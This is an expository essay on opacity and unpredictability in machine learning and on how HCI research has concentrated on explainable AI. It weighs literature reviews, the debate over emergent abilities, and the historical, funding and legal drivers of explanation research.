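# Opacity and unpredictable behaviour of machine learning in human-computer interaction research

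## What opacity and unpredictability mean in machine learning

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computer systems. For most of the field's history, those systems followed rules that programmers had written, so when users misunderstood a program, someone could change its wording, layout or code. Machine learning builds software whose behaviour comes largely from data. Users and designers often cannot find out or understand how such a system reaches its outputs, which researchers call opacity. They also often cannot say in advance what it will do, which is unpredictability. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

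### A spam filter, written and learned

A junk email filter shows how learned software differs from software written by hand. An engineer might write the filter as a short list of rules, such as one that junks any message that contains the word "lottery" and comes from a stranger. If the filter misclassifies a message, the engineer can identify the rule responsible, and can also predict what the filter will do with any message. When spammers start to spell "lottery" with a zero, somebody has to notice and add a rule.

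To build a learned filter, an engineer collects several thousand messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. Each word has a numerical weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and junks the message if the sum passes a threshold. In an invented example, "click" has the weight 0.9, "our" 0.4 and "meeting" −1.3, and the threshold is 1. A message containing "click" and "our" scores 1.3 and goes to junk. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0, so the message goes to the inbox.

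Nobody picked these numbers. They came out of a training procedure, which the philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, lay out for neural networks and which works for the word filter too. The weights start at some initial values. A loss function measures how far the filter's output lies from the label that a person gave the message. For each weight, the procedure computes the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step downhill:

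new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of the step. After many passes over the messages, the loss is low, and the engineer tests the filter on messages held back from training. If it does badly, the engineer changes the settings and trains it again.

A neural network is trained by the same procedure but has a more complicated structure. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to it and passes the result to units in the next layer. Every weight in the simple filter belongs to a word, but a single weight deep inside a network with billions of them doesn't correspond to anything people have a name for. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, trained at first to predict the next piece of a text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks,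 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People choose the architecture, the data and the loss function, and the training procedure sets the weights.

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, gives three reasons why a person cannot see how such a filter works: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. All three can apply to the same product. Philosophers of AI still build on her account, and it reached HCI early. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019), prepared for a workshop on the future of HCI, explains her argument using spam detection, card fraud and credit scoring as examples.

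Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. A company hides the word weights in its spam filter from competitors and from spammers, who could use them to write messages that evade the filter. A government agency may do the same with a system that selects tax returns for inspection. The appropriate remedy is disclosure or, where disclosure would help people cheat, a confidential audit by an independent party.

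A program can be opaque because its readers lack the skill to understand it. Writing and reading code is specialist work, so most of the people a program affects cannot read it even when it is published. The remedies are education and code written to be readable. Burrell hopes in particular for journalists and other public critics who can read programs on behalf of people who cannot.

The mismatch would remain even if the code were public and the reader were an expert. This is technical opacity, which Burrell demonstrated on two small classifiers. One is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person explaining how to tell an 8 from a 1 would talk about loops and strokes. The network sorts the digits well, but when Burrell examined what its middle layer responds to, she found no division of the task into loops, bars and strokes. The other classifier is a spam filter with word weights,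 much like the one above, which she tested on a letter from a stranger who promises a fortune in exchange for help. A human reader recognises an old swindle from its story, while the filter ignores word order and adds up the weights of individual words, many of them ordinary.

The spam filter is less opaque than the digit network. Anyone with access to the filter can list the words that pushed an email over the threshold, and that list is a kind of reason, even if no person would have given it. The digit network provides no such list. Burrell already had everything that disclosure could give her in both cases, and the skill to read it, so neither publication nor education would have helped. She proposes more modest responses to technical opacity. Builders can use simpler models with fewer inputs, institutions can keep machine learning out of decisions where people need reasons, and outsiders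 can test a system's outputs for discrimination without understanding how it works, though such testing doesn't make the system less opaque. Forcing a company to publish a million weights removes the secrecy but may not help the person whose email disappeared.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that opacity depends on both the system and the user, a point they think readers of Burrell underrate. They also distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. An engineer may be able to follow any single step in a network but still fail in practice to understand the whole, because there are too many steps or because the company retrains the model every few weeks and the version under review is obsolete before the review ends. A system is opaque in principle when no human,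 whether developer or user, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera count almost every model trained on a large dataset as both. Their second category is looser than its name suggests, because it includes systems whose mathematics nobody has worked out yet, and research can change that.

### Opaque and unpredictable are different things

Unpredictability, like opacity, is relative to a person. Someone can know how a system works but be unable to predict what it will do next, or can predict what it will do without knowing how it works.

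| | The person can say in advance what it will do | The person cannot say in advance what it will do |
|---|---|---|
| **The person can find out how it works** | A spam filter of three written rules, for the engineer who wrote them | A random-number generator with public code, for a user who does not know its starting value |
| **The person cannot find out how it works** | A lift, for most of its riders | A learned spam filter, for a user who receives a new kind of message |

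A system can be opaque without being unpredictable, and unpredictable without being opaque. Most people who ride in lifts could not describe the control logic or the brakes, but they know that pressing 4 will take them to the fourth floor. Their ignorance matters only when the lift stops between floors. The user of a random-number generator, by contrast, may have read every line of its code and will still be surprised by each number.

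Even a short rule can have this effect. Stein and Raidl use the logistic map, a formula that biologists apply to the size of an animal population from one generation to the next. Each new value is the current value *x* multiplied by (1 − *x*) and by a growth rate, here 4. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.53049, while 0.52 gives 0.99577. The procedure is fully visible and simple enough for a schoolchild to carry out, but someone who can measure the starting population only to the nearest hundredth cannot say whether the tenth generation will be medium-sized or close to the maximum.

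Opacity can produce unpredictability. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service that uses a learned system to flag threats on camera, and the system flags an unarmed man. Because nobody knows which patterns the system picked up in training, nobody could have anticipated this error or kept the system out of situations that cause it. If a guard looks at the footage, the mistake goes no further, but the same system in an autonomous weapon might fire. Human review limits the damage from surprising errors, and designers can add it even when they cannot make the system less opaque or more predictable.

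Predictability also depends on the level of detail. A mail provider may know from testing that its filter misses one spam message in a hundred, and so predict fairly well how many it will miss next month, without knowing which ones. Users deal with individual messages, so the provider's forecast can leave them as surprised by each mistake as before.

### Three senses of emergent behaviour

Much of what surprises people in learned systems is called emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody specified. The word was used earlier in physics, where Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could predict by studying a few of them. Writers on machine learning use it in at least three senses and do not always say which one they mean.

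In the broadest sense, a behaviour is emergent if it is learned rather than programmed. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that people often use the term for whatever a language model learns implicitly while training to predict text. By that standard, the weight of "our" in the spam filter is emergent. Barez and colleagues describe another example from the mid-2010s, when researchers inspected text-predicting networks by hand and found single units that nobody had designed, which tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks or how long the line had become. This sense covers nearly everything a learned model does, so the label is accurate but not very informative.

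A narrower sense, which researchers have been arguing about since 2022, applies to abilities that are missing in small models and present in large ones.

Behaviour can also emerge from interactions among the parts of a system, or between the system and the people and programs around it. Suppose thousands of subscribers mark a newsletter as spam because they cannot find the unsubscribe link. The email provider retrains its filter on those clicks, and the newsletter stops reaching the inboxes of people who wanted it. No single engineer, subscriber or line of code produced this outcome. Berti and colleagues review studies of language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps and exchange messages. In groups of these agents, shared conventions formed spontaneously, and a minority could shift them. Examining one agent alone would not have revealed these conventions.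 This sense of emergence is perhaps the most troublesome for HCI, because the user is one of the interacting parts.

### Do abilities appear suddenly with scale?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They plotted published performance results against the amount of computation used in training. On many tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing and then rose as computation increased. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights), and Google's LaMDA models could hardly do it until they reached 68 billion. On an examination covering 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while models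 of 70 to 280 billion did clearly better. The threshold for a task is not fixed, since better training data might lower it.

Their most telling example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it. GPT-3's developers, who knew the system as well as anyone, suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and proposed a different design. A different design turned out to be unnecessary, because Google's PaLM performed above chance with an ordinary design scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

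The reply came a year later. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, asked whether the jumps lay in the models or in the researcher's choice of metric. Their argument runs through a little arithmetic. A model produces text in small units called tokens, and suppose that the correct answer to a problem is ten tokens long. If *p* is the chance of getting each token right, and the chances are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is *p* to the tenth power. Let *p* climb steadily with the size of the model:

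| Chance of each token being right | Chance of all ten being right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

On a benchmark that gives credit only for perfect answers, the model scores almost nothing in the first two rows and seems to gain the ability suddenly in the last two, although it has been improving throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics like this. They could also produce such jumps deliberately. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, nobody had claimed emergent abilities for image models, whose researchers use less strict metrics, but a jump appeared when Schaeffer applied a strict one to an image model.

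Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They checked six of their tasks with a continuous measure, the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores stood at chance. They still thought the metric could not be the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit is not at issue. But choosing the highest-scoring option is itself a cut-off, which weakens their argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general case. If a hidden score grows smoothly with the scale *s* of the model, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and the benchmark result is 1 when *z* exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, then the result jumps from 0 to 1 at the scale where *a* log *s* + *b* equals τ. Anyone who knew *a*, *b* and τ could therefore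 predict where the jump would occur, but in practice people seldom know them.

By 2025 and 2026, few writers fully hold either position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists emergent abilities among the most interesting phenomena of scaling, but notes that their suddenness is contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a sudden jump in a test score proves little, so it looks for breaks that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, including word length and the make-up of the vocabulary. It finds such breaks and takes them as a sign of real reorganisation. Barez and colleagues judge that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases, because other researchers have since seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations.

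Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, whereas the newer evidence that Barez and colleagues cite against the mirage argument comes from transitions during the training of a single model. These transitions show that networks can reorganise abruptly, but not that any particular jump on the 2022 plots was such a reorganisation. A change that looks abrupt from outside can also be gradual inside the network. In one controlled study that Barez and colleagues describe, many components of a network each drifted slowly towards the same function, and only their combined effect changed sharply.

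Berti and colleagues argue that a sudden rise in the curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. Following the complexity scientists David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, they ask instead whether the network has acquired a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability, so that one could predict the behaviour from the mechanism without consulting the individual weights. This is a better question, but answering it takes much more work. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 abilities, and researchers have so far looked for such mechanisms in only a handful.

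Even if the mirage argument is right, an ability can still seem to appear suddenly to someone who uses these systems. A bookkeeper who asks for a sum applies the same all-or-nothing metric as the benchmark, because a total with one wrong digit out of ten is still wrong. A model whose accuracy per digit improves smoothly can therefore seem to the bookkeeper to have learned to add between last year's version and this year's. The smooth curve does give forecasters a trend to extrapolate. Barez and colleagues report one method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This is better than having no forecast, but its range is too short when developers scale by more than that.

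### Prediction opacity and learning opacity

Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity. *Prediction opacity* means that people do not know which patterns in the world the trained model has encoded, so they cannot say why the filter junked a particular message from a friend. Explainable AI, the effort to give people reasons for a model's outputs, addresses this kind. *Learning opacity* is a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. It leaves people unable to say why training produced this model rather than another, why "our" ended up with a high weight, or why a network learned slowly for a week and then quickly.

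Learning opacity is odd because researchers wrote the update rule, hold the data, and can record every weight at every step. Meteorologists never have such access to the atmosphere. Secrecy and poor measurement therefore cannot explain the opacity, so Stein and Raidl look for the cause in complexity, as natural scientists use the term. They find three marks of complexity in the training of neural networks.

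Training begins from weights that researchers draw at random from a distribution they choose. Stein and Raidl cite experiments from 2010 and 2015 in which small changes to that distribution had large effects. In one, a network learned its task under one distribution and failed to learn at all under another. In another, the error on new data differed by up to 12 per cent. Researchers can observe these effects but can rarely anticipate them, and they set the starting weights largely by trial and error. Stein and Raidl describe this as a lack of pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to foresee the broad character of a result without running the whole calculation.

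Training a neural network involves feedback between its weights. The slope used to adjust each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so adjusting one weight changes the slopes for the rest. Nobody has a tractable theory of how the weights change in networks of realistic size, so researchers run experiments and generalise from them. This work has the usual weaknesses of experimental research, including experiments that favour the result the researcher hoped for and statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold. Some published findings about how networks behave have failed to replicate.

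A model's behaviour can depend on details of its training data that are too fine for people to see, so inspecting the data may not reveal how the model will behave. The order of the examples also matters. Networks trained on squares and circles before irregular shapes performed differently from networks trained without that first stage. Stein and Raidl also cite an experiment in which researchers altered a single training image too slightly for the eye to detect, and the resulting model changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

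The word-weight spam filter mostly avoids the first of these problems. With the usual loss functions, its error surface has a single valley, so training reaches nearly the same solution from any starting point. A neural network's error surface has many valleys, and the starting point can affect which one training ends in. A designer who replaces the simple filter with a network may therefore gain accuracy but lose the readable list of word weights and some of the assurance that retraining will produce a similar product.

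Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a network stripped of these properties would no longer learn in the same way. They add that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than by building interpretable models from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". Their evidence does not fully support this claim. Their experiments on starting points change the distribution from which researchers draw the weights, and they admit that it is debatable whether this is a small change. Results are more consistent when researchers vary only the random draw. According to Barez and colleagues, language models trained from different draws generally acquire their abilities at similar stages, although some runs differ considerably.

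Researchers have also explained at least one puzzling training phenomenon. In *grokking*, a network masters its training examples early, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right as well. Barez and colleagues describe work on networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which the sum starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number. The researchers worked out the method that the finished network uses, which relies on trigonometric identities, and then traced it back through copies of the network saved during training. The method had developed gradually while performance on new examples stayed at chance, and the sudden improvement came as the method was completed and the network shed its memorised answers. The work overcame learning opacity for a small network with a tidy task, but the researchers had to know the finished mechanism before they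 could recognise its beginnings. According to Barez and colleagues, the same limitation applies to nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of a change in behaviour.

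## How much human-computer interaction research concerns opacity, and why

Researchers who write about machine learning and HCI often remark that the field has concentrated on opacity. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material*, "A major focus of prior work is the technical opacity of ML," without giving a count or a citation. The remark introduces their argument that designers should treat the uncertainty of machine learning as something to work with. They don't specify whose prior work they mean. The surrounding passage is about design research, a branch of HCI that studies technology by designing things, but they later call opacity one of the most urgent topics in machine-learning research itself.

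Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, make the stronger claim that most literature on AI and HCI is about explaining how systems operate. They cite earlier reviews for this. Their own review cannot test the claim, because they were looking for work that goes beyond explanation and so kept only studies in which users act on a system explicitly, intentionally and knowingly.

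A proper test needs the share of HCI papers on machine learning that are mainly about opacity, but no literature count gives it directly.

### Explainability among other topics

The closest estimate of how much HCI research concerns opacity comes from *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* by Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023). They searched the proceedings of four conferences for full papers containing "human-centered AI", "ethical AI" or "responsible AI". CHI is the main HCI conference, CSCW covers computing in groups and organisations, and AIES and FAccT cover the ethics and accountability of AI. The reviewers read 190 papers and kept 164. Explainability was a theme in 41 of those, or a quarter, while governance was a theme in 94 and fairness in 71. A paper could have several themes.

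A quarter is a large share for a single topic, but the count includes only papers that matched the search terms. It leaves out a study that tests explanations of a credit model but never uses the term "responsible AI", as well as a paper on building a gesture recogniser that has no interest in ethics. Including papers like the first would raise the share and including papers like the second would lower it, so the share for HCI as a whole could be higher or lower than a quarter.

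Tahaei and colleagues also list explainability among the topics that deserve more research, while Raees and colleagues think researchers have focused on it for too long. But the first group compares explainability with governance and fairness, and the second compares it with giving users the power to change a system.

Other reviews confirm that the topic is well established but don't measure how much research concerns it. Capel and Brereton searched only for "human-centered AI" and, according to Tahaei and colleagues, found that explainable and interpretable AI was one of four main themes. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction (v1)* (Archiwaranguprok, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,888 papers that matched the phrase "human-ai interaction" and used a language model to extract 2,037 findings from their abstracts. One of the resulting clusters is called "Machine Learning Models and Explainability",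 but the clusters group the subjects of findings rather than papers, so its size would not show what share of papers concern the topic.

Two papers from 2026 include counts, but neither measures how much HCI research concerns opacity. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) studies writing style in 14,262 papers from all 44 CHI proceedings between 1982 and 2026, a total that would make an excellent denominator for such a measure. *Position* (2026) uses a language model to survey explainability papers at three machine-learning conferences. The survey records what papers claim to do, on the grounds that explainability has no formal definition and a paper's own claim is the only way to tell that it belongs. A count of HCI papers would face the same difficulty and a worse one, because HCI researchers wrote about "intelligible" and "scrutable" systems for years before "explainable AI" became the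 usual label.

Benjamin and colleagues are therefore right if "a major focus" means one of the field's larger topics. The counts do not show that opacity is the largest topic, or that most of the field's research concerns it. None of them counts design research separately, which is probably what Benjamin and colleagues had most in mind.

### Explainable AI as a research programme

Raees and colleagues describe two strategies in explainable AI (XAI) research. Some researchers build models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. Others keep an opaque model and explain its output afterwards. Raees and colleagues say that readable models lose accuracy on complex tasks, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using them anyway when the stakes are high.

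A common way to explain an output afterwards is to vary the input and see how the output changes. Suppose a neural network gives an email a spam score of 0.92. The explanation program deletes the word "invoice" and the score falls to 0.55. It puts the word back, deletes "regards", and gets 0.91. After a few hundred variations, it fits a simple sum of word weights that approximates the network's scores for similar emails, and it shows the user the words with the largest weights. For images, comparable methods highlight the regions that contributed most to the answer. The list of words resembles the list of weights that a simple spam filter already has, but it only approximates the network and may not hold for the next email.

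Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, mapped the research on explanation published by about 2017. They started with 104 papers they knew to be formative and added 261 from a keyword search of Scopus, a database of academic literature. After removing irrelevant papers, they had 289 core papers. They then collected 12,412 papers from Google Scholar that cited at least one of the 289. A layout program placed core papers near each other when later papers cited them together, so groups of researchers who ignore each other's work appear far apart.

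The map has 28 clusters, which Abdul and colleagues sorted into nine communities:

- early AI, including expert systems
- intelligent agents and user interfaces
- sensing and context-aware systems
- interaction design and software learnability
- interpretable machine learning
- fairness, accountability and transparency
- causality
- the psychology of explanation
- education and tutoring systems

Research on agents, interfaces and sensing systems forms a close central group. Researchers in this group borrowed from one another and usually tested their explanations on users. Interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness were developing mostly separately from this group, and researchers in both fields mainly tested their methods on standard datasets.

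The newer machine-learning work was also poorly connected to the older research on explaining expert systems. Abdul and colleagues suggest that the old techniques may be obsolete, that the newer researchers may have different problems, or that they may have neglected the earlier work. The map does not show which explanation is correct. Some HCI research was isolated too, as interaction design was far from the psychology of explanation on the map.

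The map reflects the judgement of Abdul and colleagues, who added core papers when a topic they expected was missing and drew the cluster boundaries by eye, although an automatic method gave much the same grouping. The distances on the map are more trustworthy because they depend on citations by thousands of other researchers. For instance, Abdul and colleagues included software learnability because they guessed it would be relevant, but it turned out to lie far from the centre. A paper joins the map by citing a single core paper for any reason, so the total of 12,412 papers is not a count of research on opacity.

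### How often XAI researchers involve people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, measured how rarely research on explainable AI includes testing with people. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had terms for testing with people in their titles or abstracts. Three of them scored each of these papers and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some kind of study with people, which is 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

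The numerator of 253 papers is almost certainly too small. The search included a paper only if a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so the search would miss an abstract reporting "a user study with 40 participants", which is how HCI researchers usually describe their experiments. The search also ignored the body of the paper, where many machine-learning authors would put a small user test.

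Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent. Earlier reviewers who read the papers in their samples found higher proportions. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Meike Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which tested with users. In a review of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, eight did. Neither sample represents all of XAI, and the 18,254 papers include work by scientists who use explanation methods on their own data and have no outside users to test. But if Nauta's proportion held across the 18,254 papers, about 3,650 would have tested with users, nearly thirty times the number Suh and colleagues found.

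*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers in healthcare alone, which is another reason to doubt the "fewer than 1%" figure. If Suh and colleagues had found nearly all the XAI papers that report user testing, healthcare would account for roughly two-thirds of them, which is hard to believe. Testing with people is probably uncommon in XAI, but the figure depends as much on the search terms as on how common testing is.

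The 128 studies also vary in quality. Thirteen do not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, which records their impressions but cannot establish whether the explanation helped them do anything.

HCI's contribution to XAI looks small beside these totals. Only three of the 82 healthcare papers appeared at CHI, though no conference had more. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) describes a search of the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the proceedings of CHI and many other computing conferences. Before any screening for relevance, the search found 96 publications from 2000 to May 2022 that named explainable AI, or an older equivalent, in the abstract and mentioned participants or users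 in the text. HCI researchers can therefore devote a good part of their machine-learning work to explanation and still produce only a small share of the research on it.

### Language models at CHI

All these reviews draw mainly on research about systems that classify, score or recommend, but CHI has since published papers on language models too. In *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of the 4,077 full papers from the 2020 to 2024 conferences for terms such as "language model" and "ChatGPT", and found 152 papers. To check for misses, they read 200 of the papers the search had excluded and found one more, which mentioned GPT-4 once. The 153 papers are just under 4 per cent of the total. Pang and colleagues sorted them into ten topics, with some papers under more than one.

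| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Communication and writing | 35 |
| Augmenting people's capabilities | 26 |
| Education | 22 |
| Responsible computing | 19 |
| Programming | 17 |
| Reliability and validity of language models | 16 |
| Well-being and health | 14 |
| Design | 13 |
| Accessibility and ageing | 12 |
| Creativity | 9 |

Explanation is not one of the listed topics. The closest is reliability and validity, which includes a tool that marks probable fabrications in a model's answer. The absence is only weak evidence that few papers study explanation, because most of the topics are areas of use. A study of how to explain a model's advice to doctors would count as health, and Pang and colleagues classify as design a set of interviews that covered designers' need for transparency in models.

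Pang and colleagues also recorded what each project used the language model for. In 96 of the 153 papers, the model powered a system that the researchers built or proposed. Another 36 examined how people perceive language models, and only 15 studied the properties of the models themselves. About 61 per cent of the papers contributed a tool or prototype, compared with 24.5 per cent in an earlier analysis of CHI papers by Wobbrock and Kientz. Pang and colleagues think language models may have made prototypes easier to build.

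Researchers instead mention opacity when they discuss the limitations of their studies. In 12 papers, they warned that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and in 13, that it may make things up. The most common performance limitation, reported in 26 papers, was unspecified errors or biases in the model. Nearly all the researchers used closed models, which are opaque both for technical reasons and because companies keep information about them secret. A company may also change its model before anyone repeats the study.

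*Reasoning About Reasoning* (2025) reviews a larger set, 258 CHI papers over six years. The two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate because the searches differed. The paper examines how HCI researchers treat the apparent reasoning of language models. It concludes that important aspects of how models produce that reasoning, and how to evaluate it, remain obscure in HCI writing, and it offers questions for researchers to consider before relying on that reasoning.

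Most CHI papers on language models put the models to use, and few investigate how the models work. These counts don't establish that language models have drawn attention away from explanation. CHI may have accepted more papers on applications without accepting fewer on explanation. Testing this would require coding CHI papers from before and after 2020 in the same way, and Pang and colleagues deliberately left out papers that mention only "artificial intelligence" in general. In their commentary *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026) complain of "rampant LLM-ification" in HCI, but they cite Pang and colleagues, so the complaint adds no new evidence.

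### Intelligibility before deep learning

HCI researchers were concerned with what systems reveal to their users long before they studied machine learning. Jakob Nielsen's usability heuristics, a checklist from the early 1990s that designers still use, begin with visibility of system status (a progress bar, for example) and include user control (an undo command). Hornbæk and colleagues observe that HCI teaching still draws on ideas of interaction from the desktop era, when the same input reliably gave the same output. Users who could see the current state of a desktop system could usually work out what would happen next. A machine-learned spam filter can show users that it moved a message to junk, yet leave them not knowing why, or what will happen to the next message.

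These norms make explanation an obvious response for someone trained in HCI, though it is an inference that they caused the later research. Abdul and colleagues find that feedback and similar design principles are central to the vocabulary of interaction design, but a shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the norms led to the research.

HCI's criticism of AI began with planning. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people using a photocopier whose built-in help system was designed on the assumption that they were following a plan. Instead, people improvised in response to what happened. The machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as opening a cover or pressing a button, so its instructions often fitted a situation the users were no longer in. Suchman's main subject was what a machine cannot detect about its user, which is nearly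 the reverse of opacity, and the system she studied had no learned model. The evidence of her influence is indirect. Abdul and colleagues report that later critics of context-aware computing echoed her argument that simple representations could not capture real situations.

Software that explains its output originated in AI, where interest in explanation rose and fell with each technology. In the 1970s, programmers built expert systems, which applied rules obtained from specialists, often in medicine. When a doctor asked why the program had reached a conclusion, it could display the rules it had used. Neural networks had no rules to display, so from the 1990s researchers worked on extracting approximate rules from them. Others developed explanations for probabilistic networks and, in the 2000s, for recommender systems.

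In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at CHI whether people should operate software themselves or delegate to it. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which a user can, for example, drag a file to a folder, see it move and drag it back. He wanted users to be able to predict and control what their computers did, more than to understand how they worked. Maes, who built software agents that learned from watching their users, thought people faced too much information to handle every task by hand.

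Abdul and colleagues mention the debate as background to explainable systems but don't trace any later work to it, so treating it as a cause is another inference. Its subject has come back, however, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, who include Maes, write that generative AI has given it "renewed relevance".

The best-documented early source of HCI's explanation research is a paper on context-aware systems. These are rooms, phones and household devices that act on sensor readings without waiting for a command, and researchers were building them by 2001. Someone in such a room may not know that it has sensed anything. Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards proposed that these systems should be intelligible, meaning that they should tell people "what they know, how they know it" and what they are doing with the information. Abdul and colleagues credit this proposal with stimulating the work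 that followed. Some researchers built interfaces that put a system's rules into words or pictures, and others wrote toolkits so that developers could add answers to users' questions. The idea of letting users ask "why" came from research on helping programmers find faults. Researchers also worked on feedforward, which means cues that help people predict what a system will do.

Many of those systems ran on rules that somebody had written. If a system turned the heating down because nobody had moved for an hour, it could display that as the exact reason. Researchers who applied the same approach to learned models still tried to explain why a system had done something, but often could not give an exact answer.

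### Deep learning, military funding and European law

The revival of research on explanation in the 2010s may have had several causes at once. The main evidence for them is what researchers wrote about their own field. Abdul and colleagues name three: the success of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), a funding programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and European data-protection law.

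Deep learning is the development most directly connected to this research. Once networks with many layers outperformed readable models at recognising images and processing language, developers adopted them and lost the readable rules. Earlier neural networks were hard to read too, but they produced only a small literature on rule extraction, which Abdul and colleagues found still isolated from the rest of the research decades later. Wider use probably explains the difference. Opacity had troubled only specialists when it was confined to laboratories, but by the 2010s organisations were applying algorithms to loans, diagnoses and bail decisions, and the people affected had reason to ask questions.

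DARPA's Explainable AI programme, announced in 2016, paid for research and helped to establish the abbreviation XAI, but it expanded a line of work that already existed. Abdul and colleagues write that the programme drove the surge of interest, yet their own list of workshops on explanation starts in 2005, and a series on fairness and transparency in machine learning had run since 2014. A citation map contains no funding data, so it cannot show how much the programme expanded this work, and money for machine-learning laboratories would explain HCI's interest only indirectly. Industry also paid for AI research. Tahaei and colleagues cite a sample of 149 academics at four North American universities in which about half of those with known funding had received money from large technology companies, though this does not show which topics the companies favoured.

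The European law is the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and in force from May 2018. Abdul and colleagues, like many computer scientists, describe it as including a "right to explanation", but lawyers disagreed over whether it does. Its binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, and to contest such a decision and have a human review it. Only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions obtaining an explanation of a particular decision. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people were entitled to a general description of how a system works, but not to the reasons for the decision in their own case. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps a person to use the other rights.

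The EU's Court of Justice came close to the second view in February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is more explicit. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems the right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation that used the system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for those organisations to interpret the output. The research began before the Act, but the Act gives researchers a reason to continue it.

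The only evidence that the data-protection law influenced research is that researchers cited it as a motive. Some may have chosen the topic for other reasons and cited the law to show that the topic matters. The lawyers' dispute hardly mattered to the law's influence, because a researcher who believed in 2018 that companies would soon have to explain every automated decision had a reason to work on explanations, even if that belief was wrong.

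HCI researchers also had a professional motive, which Abdul and colleagues state openly. Machine-learning researchers were producing explanations but seldom testing them on real users, so HCI, which has methods for studying users, "should take the lead". Convenience may have been another motive, though this is a guess, because researchers rarely mention such motives in print. An HCI researcher can take a finished model, design several explanations for it and compare them in an experiment, without training a model or waiting to see what it does in use.

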